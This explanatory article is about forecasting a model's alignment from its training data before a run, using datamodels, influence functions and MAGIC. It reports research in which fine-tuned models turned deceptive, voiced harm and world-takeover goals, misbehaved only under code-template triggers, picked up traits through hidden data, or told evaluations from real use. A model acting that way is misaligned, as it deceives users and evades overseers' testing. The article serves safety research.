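# Predicting a model's behavior from its training data before the training run

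## What a forecast from training data has to predict

A large language model is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training usually happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset, often example conversations that show the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. The training recipe is the full specification of a training run: the data, the objective, the order of stages, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step.

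People usually find out what a training recipe does by running it and testing the resulting model. But the dataset exists before the run starts, so it should be possible to predict from it how the target model, the one the run would produce, will behave. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Forecasting* that such forecasts matter most where AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments and no human is there to catch a misaligned model (one that deceives its users, say) after the fact. In that situation, an approver, the person or body that decides whether a proposed run may start, has the recipe but no weights to test.

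### The quantity to forecast

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses notation that also works well for forecasting. For an input x, a learning algorithm A and a dataset D, f(x; A, D) is the outcome of training a model on D with A and evaluating it on x. The paper deliberately leaves "outcome" open, so it can be the size of the model's error on x or how often the model gives a particular answer. For fine-tuning, A has to include the starting model as well as the training settings.

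Training involves chance, for example in the order in which the examples arrive. Change the random seed and the same recipe yields a somewhat different model, so f is a random variable. The natural thing to predict is its average over seeds:

F(x; A, D) = E[ f(x; A, D) ]

An approver, however, will get one model rather than an average. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 openly available models on the same flawed code, using two seeds for each. Three of the 12 became significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, lost 0.99 points of alignment relative to a control on a ten-point scale with one seed, too little to be significant, and 2.06 points with the other. Some of that gap may be measurement noise. Even a perfect forecast of F would leave real doubt about how a particular run will turn out, which is a good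 reason to ask forecasters for probabilities.

Chen and colleagues do so. Their forecaster receives a target model, a dataset and a failure mode such as deception, and outputs the probability that fine-tuning will raise that failure mode. The event counts as having happened only if the rise is statistically significant and also larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. (Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, holds over 5,000 such questions.)

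Forecasting shares much of its mathematics with data attribution, which identifies the training examples responsible for something a trained model has done. Someone doing attribution already knows which behavior to explain, whereas a forecaster starts with only a dataset and has to decide which behaviors to ask about. *Mass Producing Training Data With Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the space of possible side effects (changes in behavior outside the domain the data is about) is too large to check. A good record at attribution is therefore weak evidence that a method can forecast.

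### Loss, behavior and values

How hard the forecast is depends heavily on what goes in the place of f.

Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text, is the easiest thing to forecast. It averages over many words and responds to changes in the data in much the same way in small and large models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared language models trained on ten different data distributions. It found that the losses of a model with 57 million parameters (weights) generally rose and fell with those of a 760-million-parameter model, although the small one used 175 times less compute. Engineers can use this result when choosing data, but an approver can learn almost nothing from it about whether the target model will lie.

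A named behavior, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), is harder because someone has to define it and build a test for it. Chen and colleagues use 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, each with exactly one misaligned option, and record how often the model picks that option, which gives a definite number to forecast. In one question, a user says it is smart to put all his savings into high-risk investments and asks the model to agree; the sycophantic option congratulates him. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the test is a proxy for how a model behaves in free conversation.

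Values are even harder to predict. "Values" here means dispositions that hold in situations nobody tested, and two models can agree on every test question while differing elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose training mix included insecure code. These models gave misaligned answers more often when the prompt contained a code template than when the same questions came without one. A forecaster asked only about the questions without a template could have predicted those answers exactly and still missed the worse behavior.

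Even with the finished model's weights, nobody can fully check a forecast of its values. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 compares the model with the company's written account of the character it wants, using 15 dimensions and about 1,000 simulated conversations, but says the dimensions do not cover the whole account. In the same card, the UK AI Security Institute, which tested an early version, reports that the model could reliably distinguish the institute's evaluations from real use when asked to. Testers therefore infer a model's values from a sample of situations, some of which the model can recognize as tests.

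### Why reading the data is not enough

Training on honest, competent examples probably often produces an honest, competent model, but this has also failed badly. An approver therefore can't rely only on having careful people read the dataset.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as a reader of the data would have expected, but it also expressed willingness to harm people and goals like taking over the world in reply to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data. They had described the experiment to experts before publishing, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that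 the experts' responses showed the result was highly unexpected.

The measured size of the effect depends on how the questions are chosen. Schreiber and Goldstein recount that Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. A reader commenting on the post by Turner and colleagues puts the second figure at 5.7%, compares it with 5.2% for a jailbroken GPT-4o, and doubts that there is any "broad" misalignment. This is a fair criticism of the 20% figure, but other evidence still supports the finding. Schreiber and Goldstein measured a rise of 13.4 percentage points in GPT-4o, using 240 new prompts and a model trained on secure code as the control. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all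 four model families it examined, but it used the original eight questions, so any bias in their selection affects its results too.

The effect is real, then, but a forecaster needs to know when it will appear, and here the evidence is messy:

- Only 2 of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned on both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Yet Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model with half a billion parameters, using bad medical, financial and sports advice in place of code. Some of their models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time.
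- How bad the data looks is a poor guide. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o slightly more than obviously wrong advice did. Turner and colleagues saw the opposite with medical advice, where telling people to eat a rusty nail did more damage than wrongly advising them to take iron supplements.
- The length of the run matters too. In one of the runs by Schreiber and Goldstein, the model DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment up to that point. Same data, different stopping point, different model.

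Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that one model can pass a trait to another through data that does not mention the trait, which they called subliminal learning. A reader can see that something is wrong with insecure code, but would see no sign of the trait in this data. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes an example in which a "teacher" model receives the instruction "My favorite color is emerald" and then writes sequences of numbers. A "student" model trains only on those numbers. Afterwards, the student is more likely than before to answer emerald when asked for its favorite color.

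In the original result, the teacher and student had to start from the same pretrained weights, a condition that *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) restates. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for this. If two models start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends to move the student's weights toward the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) holds that the condition is strict.

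A student model can probably pick up a teacher's preferences without sharing its base model, at least when the models are small. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed animal preferences between models of 160 million parameters and counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though one student gained 61. Sharing a base model makes transfer far stronger, but an approver cannot treat a different base model as a guarantee against it.

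The effect is hard to forecast because it depends on which model wrote the data and which model will learn from it, and neither fact appears in the data. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number, and 40–92% of the transfer survived in one family of models and 5–36% in another. Some of the signal therefore lies in number frequencies, which software could detect even if a human reader never would.

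Both of these examples were built in a laboratory. The case closest to an approver's real situation comes from a commercial product. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 training focused on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents, and later discovered that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It removed the training for the successor, Opus 4.8. Neither subject sounds alarming, and robustness against adversarial agents even sounds protective.

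Removing it lowered the model's earnings in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. At the maximum effort setting, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At the "high" setting, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Andon Labs saw no clear instances of the earlier misconduct in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic describes as easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The balances measure business performance rather than dishonesty, for which Anthropic gives no figure in its account of the episode. The two models may well differ in other ways too.

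Ye and colleagues cite the episode as a "dataset" with a surprising side effect, one of the few known from practice. It was part of their motivation for building DSSE-1, a collection of thousands of such datasets. Anthropic, however, writes of "training" and "training environments", which fits reinforcement learning at least as well as a file of examples. If Anthropic used reinforcement learning, there were tasks and a way of grading answers, but no fixed set of answers that anyone could have read beforehand.

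### Scoring a forecast

We can compare forecasts of loss and named behaviors with outcomes to determine how often a method has been right. Values, strictly speaking, don't provide such outcomes, so a forecaster's record on values only shows how often it correctly predicted the results of the tests used as proxies for them.

Accuracy is a bad measure when the event is rare. About 22% of Chen and colleagues' test cases turned out badly, so a forecaster who always answers "no problem" is right about 78% of the time but identifies none of the bad cases.

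AUROC avoids this because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives five datasets probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of making a model deceptive, and after training, only the datasets given 0.7 and 0.3 have done so. Pairing each of those two with each of the other three gives six pairs. The forecaster ordered five pairs correctly and one incorrectly (0.3 against 0.4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

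The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For the same five datasets, the score is (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) / 5, or about 0.16. Answering 0.5 every time always scores 0.25, which people often quote as the baseline, but it is too easy to beat when events are rare. With a 22% base rate, a forecaster who knows only the base rate and answers 0.22 every time scores about 0.17.

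Dividing all five forecasts by ten leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83, but the Brier score rises to 0.36 because the forecaster now gives chances of only 7% and 3% to two events that happened. The new forecasts are poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 proposed runs a 20% chance of trouble, about ten of them should go wrong. If 25 do, an approver who relied on the 20% figure has been accepting far more risk than intended. Calibration alone is not enough, because the forecaster who answers 0.22 every time is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but cannot tell a dangerous dataset from a safe one.

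Many outcomes are quantities and not yes-or-no events, and for these researchers mostly use rank correlation. Put the datasets in order of predicted outcome, put them in order of actual outcome, and compare. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a forecaster ranks four datasets 1, 2, 3, 4 by the loss they will produce and the true ranking is 1, 3, 2, 4, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated ones come out near 0. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Khaddaj and colleagues call a standard way to evaluate data attribution, is this same correlation computed over models trained on random subsets of one dataset. Like AUROC it concerns order alone, so a method can score well on it and still be far off about how large an effect will be.

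## Datamodels and the regression behind them

A datamodel is a simple function, usually linear, that predicts a trained model's output from which examples were in its training set. Ilyas and colleagues trained hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers on different subsets of one dataset, recorded how each classifier handled a given test image, and fitted a regression to the results. Training a large language model that many times would take too much compute, but most later methods that require far less training try to predict the same thing.

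### From random subsets to regression weights

Take a training set of d examples and one test input x. The procedure is:

1. Draw a random subset that contains a fixed fraction α of the training examples.
2. Train a model on that subset and record its output on x.
3. Repeat this m times, with a new subset each time.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from the membership of the subset.
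5. Test the regression on subsets it was not fitted to.

For step 4, each subset becomes a list of d zeros and ones, where zⱼ is 1 if example j is in the subset and 0 if it isn't. The regression uses nothing else about the examples, so what they contain plays no part. Its prediction is

g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θ_d z_d

The weight θⱼ is roughly the average output of the models that had example j minus the average output of those that did not. To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues minimize

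(1/m) Σᵢ ( g(zⁱ) − fᵢ )² + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

where zⁱ is the membership list of the i-th subset and fᵢ is the output of the model trained on it. The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second, known as a LASSO penalty, pushes most weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that the answer for one test image depends on only a few training images. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and its value matters a lot. With no penalty, a regression on 300,000 trained models had a larger error on new subsets than one on 10,000 models with the best λ.

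For the output, they recorded the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A positive margin means the model classified x correctly. They didn't record only whether the answer was correct, because that ignores how confident the model was, and least-squares regression is poorly suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. At α = 50%, the team trained 300,000 networks. Each took 17 seconds on one A100 chip, so a machine with eight chips could train 40,000 a day and the full set in about a week. The team could reuse the same networks for every test image and had to redo only the regression.

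The researchers tested the predictions on new random halves of the data, training 100 networks on each half and averaging their margins. Predicted and actual margins correlated at more than 0.99. This correlation was computed across many test images, some of which are easy for a network trained on almost any half of the data, so part of it reflects differences in difficulty between images. But the relationship also holds within each of the three individual images the paper plots.

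Predicting the effect of removing chosen examples is a harder test, because the regression was fitted only to random subsets. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images at a time, chosen, for example, for their similarity to the test image or their large weights. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a second image dataset. They also used the weights to search for the smallest removal that would make a network misclassify a given image. For about half of the 300 test images they examined, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough.

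### Adding up weights, and when it fails

Suppose x is a photograph of a cat, and the training set has only four images. The regression has produced a baseline θ₀ of −0.3 and these made-up weights: +2.0 for a very similar cat, +0.8 for another cat, −1.5 for a dog in the same pose, and 0 for a truck. With all four images, the predicted margin is −0.3 + 2.0 + 0.8 − 1.5 + 0 = 1.0, so the model should get x right. Without the similar cat, the predicted margin falls to −1.0, and the model should get x wrong. Removing the dog as well raises the margin to 0.5, while removing the truck doesn't affect it.

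All of this assumes additivity, meaning that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the training set. Two identical copies of an image can break this assumption. Suppose the margin is 1 if the model trained on at least one copy and 0 if it trained on neither. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of being in the subset, the best linear fit has a baseline of 0.25 and gives each copy a weight of 0.5.

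| Copies in the training set | Actual margin | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| First only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Second only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

Removing one of the two copies changes nothing, but the datamodel predicts a drop of 0.5. It correctly predicts a drop of 1 from removing both, but only because α is 50%. In general, each copy has a weight of 1 − α, so the predicted drop from removing both would be 0.5 at α = 75% and 1.8 at α = 10%.

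The error grows with the number of copies. With ten, a random half of the data almost always contains at least one, so the margin rarely changes and each copy gets a weight of about 0.002. The datamodel then predicts that removing all ten will lower the margin by 0.02, when it actually falls by 1. At α = 10%, each copy has a weight of 0.39, so the predicted drop is 3.9. This is far too large, but the weights do show that these examples matter. This is probably one reason why Ilyas and colleagues, who also fitted datamodels at 10%, 20% and 75%, found that each fraction was better for some kinds of removal and worse for others.

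Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give the exact function for cases like this. If a model answers correctly only when it has at least one example from each of several interchangeable groups G₁, …, G_k, then

v(z) = Πₕ [ 1 − Πⱼ∈Gₕ (1 − zⱼ) ]

For one group of two copies, this is z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, and a linear datamodel has no term for the product z₁z₂. Conversely, a question may require two facts, each from a different document. The function is then z₁z₂, and neither document helps without the other.

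How much interactions matter depends on the data. Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers to chain three arithmetic steps, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data came in 24 groups, some of which taught the same step. After being fitted to results from 1,024 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets, a datamodel with compactly stored product terms had 89% less prediction error than the linear one. They designed this task to contain strong interactions, so it is close to a worst case for the linear datamodel. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on different subsets of facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on new subsets and the one with product terms explained 67%. Additivity seems to be a usable but fairly rough approximation for that kind of fine-tuning.

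### What the linear datamodeling score measures

Researchers mostly compare estimators of these weights by their LDS. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the formal definition. Draw random subsets S₁, …, S_M of the training data. For each test input q, let G_q(S) be the estimator's prediction for subset S, and let F_q(S) be the average output of models retrained on S. Then

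LDS = (1/Q) Σ_q ρ( [G_q(S₁), …, G_q(S_M)], [F_q(S₁), …, F_q(S_M)] )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation and Q is the number of test inputs. Because the correlation is computed separately for each input and only then averaged, an estimator gets no credit for telling easy inputs from hard ones. LDS values are therefore not comparable with the pooled 0.99 above.

Researchers can't observe F_q(S) directly, so they retrain on each subset with a few random seeds and average the results. The remaining noise lowers every estimator's score. Vary and colleagues show that, for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the observed score is the true score divided by √(1 + r/R), where R is the number of seeds per subset and r is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimate that r is 3.43 for CIFAR-10, which means that the seed affects the output for a typical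 test image more than the choice of which half of the data to use. A perfect estimator would score only about 0.48 with one seed per subset and about 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, r is 0.39 and a perfect estimator would score 0.96 with five seeds, so a low score on that task is mostly due to the estimator's errors.

A high score also doesn't rule out the duplicate problem. Over random halves of the data, the linear fit in the table above has a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual margins, but it wrongly predicts the effect of removing one copy.

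### TRAK: gradients in place of retraining

The method in *TRAK* (2023) needs between one and 100 trained models, where the regression needed hundreds of thousands. It uses the gradient of the model's output on each example, which is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, giving how fast the output would change if that parameter changed slightly. TRAK uses this list as a description of the example and treats the network as if it were a linear classifier working from those descriptions. This is convenient because statisticians have a closed formula for the effect of dropping one example from a linear classifier.

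The gradients first have to shrink, since a list with millions of entries for each example would be unmanageable. Multiplying by a random matrix compresses each one to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. With φ(·) for a compressed gradient, the score of training example zᵢ for test input x is

φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(zᵢ) · (1 − pᵢ)

The rows of Φ are the compressed gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the model's probability for the right answer on zᵢ. An example scores highly if its gradient resembles that of x in ways that few other training examples share, and if pᵢ is not already close to 1. TRAK then averages over the trained models. It predicts the output for a subset by adding up the scores of its members, so it is still additive.

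The savings in computation greatly reduce accuracy. With a single model, TRAK had an LDS of 0.096 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, still better than every earlier gradient method in the comparison. Averaging over more models raises the score considerably. Keeping more numbers per gradient raises it at first, then lowers it.

### DsDm: choosing pretraining data by weight

Linear weights make it easy to choose data. *DsDm* (2024) treats the selection of a language model's training set as an optimization problem. Given target tasks, a learning algorithm and a pool of candidate text, the goal is to find the training set that gives the best performance on the tasks. Trying every possible set is impractical, but with a linear datamodel of the loss on the target tasks, the set of a given size with the lowest predicted loss is the documents whose weights lower it most. The weights come from a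 model smaller than the one to be trained. The paper reports that this method reliably improved performance on the target tasks, and that choosing targets similar to the expected uses also helped on tasks not used for the selection.

DsDm is evidence that datamodels can guide decisions about real language-model data, at least when the goal is to predict loss. It also has the duplicate problem. If two documents are near-copies and both have good weights, picking from the top of the list takes both. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) makes this objection to ranking methods in general, because they ignore all interactions between examples.

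### MAGIC and the scores of 2025 and 2026

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) got much higher scores by changing both the question and the method. They hold every source of chance fixed, including the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the same dataset always produces the same model and seed noise no longer limits the score. The task is to predict how that particular model would have turned out with different data.

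MAGIC gives each training example i a multiplier wᵢ on its contribution to the training loss, normally 1, or 0 if the example is absent. It saves the intermediate states of the training run and works backward through every step to compute the exact derivative of the final output with respect to each wᵢ. Influence functions estimate this same derivative. The predicted effect of removing a set of examples is minus the sum of their derivatives.

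The training procedure has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the multipliers changes these derivatives only a little. Many standard procedures are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. The other limitation is computation, since each test input needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much as training the model once.

For random removals of 1% of the data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for rival methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, it scored 0.97 after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and answers), while the rivals did no better than chance. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, reports 0.983 on GPT-2 using a separate implementation, so the result doesn't depend on one team's code.

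*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed when there are many test inputs. One backward pass can handle any weighted sum of outputs, so its method, SPELL, picks a limited number of informative sums and reconstructs the individual scores from them. The table compares SPELL with MAGIC and two older approaches, EK-FAC and SOURCE. EK-FAC estimates influence functions from a finished model, and SOURCE approximates the backward pass by dividing the training run into a few segments.

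| Estimator | Setting | LDS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | 0.91 | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues |
| MAGIC | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | 0.78 | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues |
| MAGIC | 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned on short stories, 1% or 5% removed | above 0.99 | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues |
| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 inputs | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | 0.45 | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues |
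| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 inputs | Same language model, 1% removed | 0.55 | Chen, Golubovic and colleagues |
| EK-FAC, average of ten models | GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, 50% removed | 0.46 | Vary and colleagues |
| SOURCE | GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | Quirke and colleagues |
| EK-FAC | GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.26 | Quirke and colleagues |

The two EK-FAC rows show how much a score can change between test setups that sound similar. MAGIC's lead over the other methods within a single setup is too large to be explained by such differences between setups.

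MAGIC's scores depend on the removals being small. It predicts by extrapolating linearly from the full dataset, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that its predictions get worse as more data is removed, up to the 20% they tested. Small random removals are also an easy test of additivity. If 1% of the data is removed at random, the chance of losing both copies of a duplicated example is about 1 in 10,000, so an estimator can score very well without being tested on that case.

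### A new dataset has no weights

Someone deciding whether to approve a training run usually wants to know about a newly written dataset. Ilyas and colleagues' regression can't predict the effect of such a dataset, because its weights apply only to particular examples in a pool on which many models have already trained. A new example has no weight until new models train with and without it. Estimating weights for the whole dataset means repeating the proposed run many times on parts of the data, which defeats the purpose of a forecast unless the trial models take much less compute to train than the target model.

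The alternative is to match each new example to old ones and borrow their weights. This idea has some support on CIFAR-10, where the training images with the largest weights tended to look like the test image. For language models, however, Quirke and colleagues write that the wording or meaning of training data typically doesn't predict its influence. Subliminal learning is the extreme case. Matching by content would give number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for emerald the same weights as number sequences from any other model, even though the teacher's sequences can pass on that preference.

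Gradient methods are less restricted, since anyone with an existing model can compute its gradient on an example it has never trained on. TRAK could score a new dataset this way before the run. But the LDS values above come from removing examples that the models had trained on, so they are weak evidence of how well TRAK's scores predict the effect of adding new ones.

If a developer has already run a recipe and proposes running it again with 1% of the examples removed, MAGIC could probably predict the result very well for any output it can differentiate, provided that the new run keeps the same seed and data order. This does not extend to a recipe with a new dataset.

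In reinforcement learning, even the pool of training data does not exist before the run. *RL-IF* (2026) computes an LDS for simulated robots, but it does so by removing random batches of attempts recorded during training and then retraining.

### A datamodel of a trait

Most results so far concern the loss or margin on single inputs. Mathematically, the output could also be a trait such as sycophancy, but this would take some care to set up.

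The trait has to be measured as a number, preferably a continuous one, for the reasons that led Ilyas and colleagues to use the margin. The multiple-choice tests in *Alignment Forecasting* would work. One could record how much more probability the model gives to the sycophantic option than to the most likely alternative, averaged over all the questions, instead of counting how often it picks the sycophantic option. Averaging also makes MAGIC practical, because a single backward pass covers all the questions.

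The subsets also need to differ in how much of the trait they produce. Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure coding answers are all alike in the relevant respect. If 3,000 of them are enough to misalign a model, every random half of the dataset will do it, and every example will get a weight near zero, as with the ten copies. The experiment would be more informative if it mixed these examples with harmless data and either used small subsets or added and removed whole sources at a time.

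Estimating the effects of whole sources instead of individual examples also reduces the number of runs. Ilyas and colleagues trained six networks for every training image, and at that ratio, 6,000 examples would require 36,000 fine-tuning runs. Heidari and colleagues needed about 1,000 runs for 24 groups. That many runs is feasible with a small model, but the results don't show the effects of individual examples within a source. Each subset would also need several seeds, because Schreiber and Goldstein found that the same data misaligned a model with one seed but not with another.

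When a trait shows up only in free conversation, there may be no fixed answer whose probability can be recorded. Quirke and colleagues describe a method for such cases. The model writes several answers to a prompt that tends to bring out the behavior, a second language model grades how strongly each answer shows it, and the grades are used to build a quantity with a gradient. They report that Jaburi and colleagues used this method in 2025 to trace emergent misalignment to particular training examples. Filtering out those examples reduced the misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a leading classifier of harmful data. This is good evidence that attribution can work for a trait, but the graded answers came from a model that was already misaligned, so the method could be applied only after that model had been trained.

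## Influence functions used before the run

A datamodel finds an example's effect by training many models with and without it. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model, using calculus to estimate how the model's output would change if the example counted slightly more or less. Hampel introduced the idea to statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Because the formula uses the trained weights, a forecast made before training needs a substitute for them.

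### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimize the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) start by adding a term ε L(z, θ) to this average, where z is the example of interest and ε is a small number. Setting ε to 1/N has the same effect as adding one copy of z to the training set, and setting it to −1/N has the same effect as removing an existing copy. The best parameters are now a function of ε, written θ(ε).

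At a minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so differentiating the left side with respect to ε must also give zero. At ε = 0, the result is

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J. It measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from θ*, so large values mean that the existing data holds the parameters firmly in place. Rearranging gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). For an output f, such as the probability of a particular answer, the chain rule then gives the influence function:

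influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

From right to left, the example's gradient gives the direction in which it pushes the parameters, the inverse Hessian determines how far they move, and the gradient of f measures how much that movement affects the output. Dividing the product by N gives the estimated change from adding z once. The influence of several examples is the sum of their individual influences.

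A one-parameter model fitted to the data 1, 2 and 3 with the squared loss L = (x − θ)² is enough to check this. The best θ is the mean, 2. Every point's loss has a second derivative of 2, so H = 2. If we add the point 6, the gradient of its loss at θ = 2 is −2(6 − 2) = −8, which makes the influence 8/2 = 4. With ε = 1/3, the formula predicts that θ will rise by 1.33. The true rise is 1.00, because the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3.

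The estimate is too high because it uses the curvature from the old data and leaves out the curvature the new point adds. The exact shift is 4ε/(1 + ε), but the formula gives 4ε. For a single new point, the relative error is 1/N, which is 33% here and would be under 0.02% with 6,000 examples. The relative error grows with the size of the addition. Adding 100 copies of 6 to the three original points would raise the mean by 3.9, but the formula predicts a rise of 133.

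The formula also gives equal and opposite shifts for adding and removing the same value. It predicts +0.33 from adding a second 3 and −0.33 from removing the only 3, but the true shifts are +0.25 and −0.50. The output f can introduce a further inaccuracy. If f is the squared error on a test value of 5, its gradient is −6, so the predicted change from adding the 6 is −6 × 1.33 = −8. The actual change is −5, because the squared error falls from 9 to 4.

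### Making the Hessian manageable

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. Researchers used to approximate the product with H⁻¹ iteratively, often over thousands of steps that each took at least as long as computing a gradient. The largest model studied this way was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues reached 52 billion parameters with an approximation from the K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) family.

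K-FAC makes two simplifications. It ignores curvature between layers, so each layer has its own much smaller table. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is the product of the signal arriving at the weight's input and the error signal at its output, and K-FAC treats these two signals as statistically independent. The layer's table then reduces to two small ones, A for the inputs and S for the error signals:

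H_layer ≈ A ⊗ S, so H_layer⁻¹ ≈ A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of A multiplies the whole of S. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so the full table has 10¹² entries, while A and S together have two million. EK-FAC, the version that Grosse and colleagues used, takes another pass over the data to correct the strength of the curvature in each direction. The correction may not be worth the extra pass, since *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 between scores with and without it on a GPT-2-type model.

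The order of the calculation also saves work because researchers multiply the output's gradient by H⁻¹ only once. Each training example then needs only its own gradient and a dot product with the result. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) took about 19 minutes to score 1,000 fine-tuning examples, not counting the time spent estimating the inverse Hessian. At that rate, scoring 6,000 examples would take about two hours, which is short enough not to hold up an approver.

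Many teams save more time by leaving out some layers, though they disagree about which. Grosse and colleagues kept only the feed-forward layers, which process each word position separately. Kowal and colleagues usually kept only the attention layers, which combine information across positions, and found that these did about as well and used much less memory. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that attention layers held 25% of the analyzed parameters of a very small model but contributed only 14.5% of total influence.

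### What the formula approximates in a neural network

The derivation assumed that training had reached a single best set of parameters. Neural networks break this assumption in two ways. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss may then still curve downward in some directions. Grosse and colleagues cite several studies that found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks. In 2022, Bae and colleagues split the error into five sources and traced most of it to three that come from these two problems.

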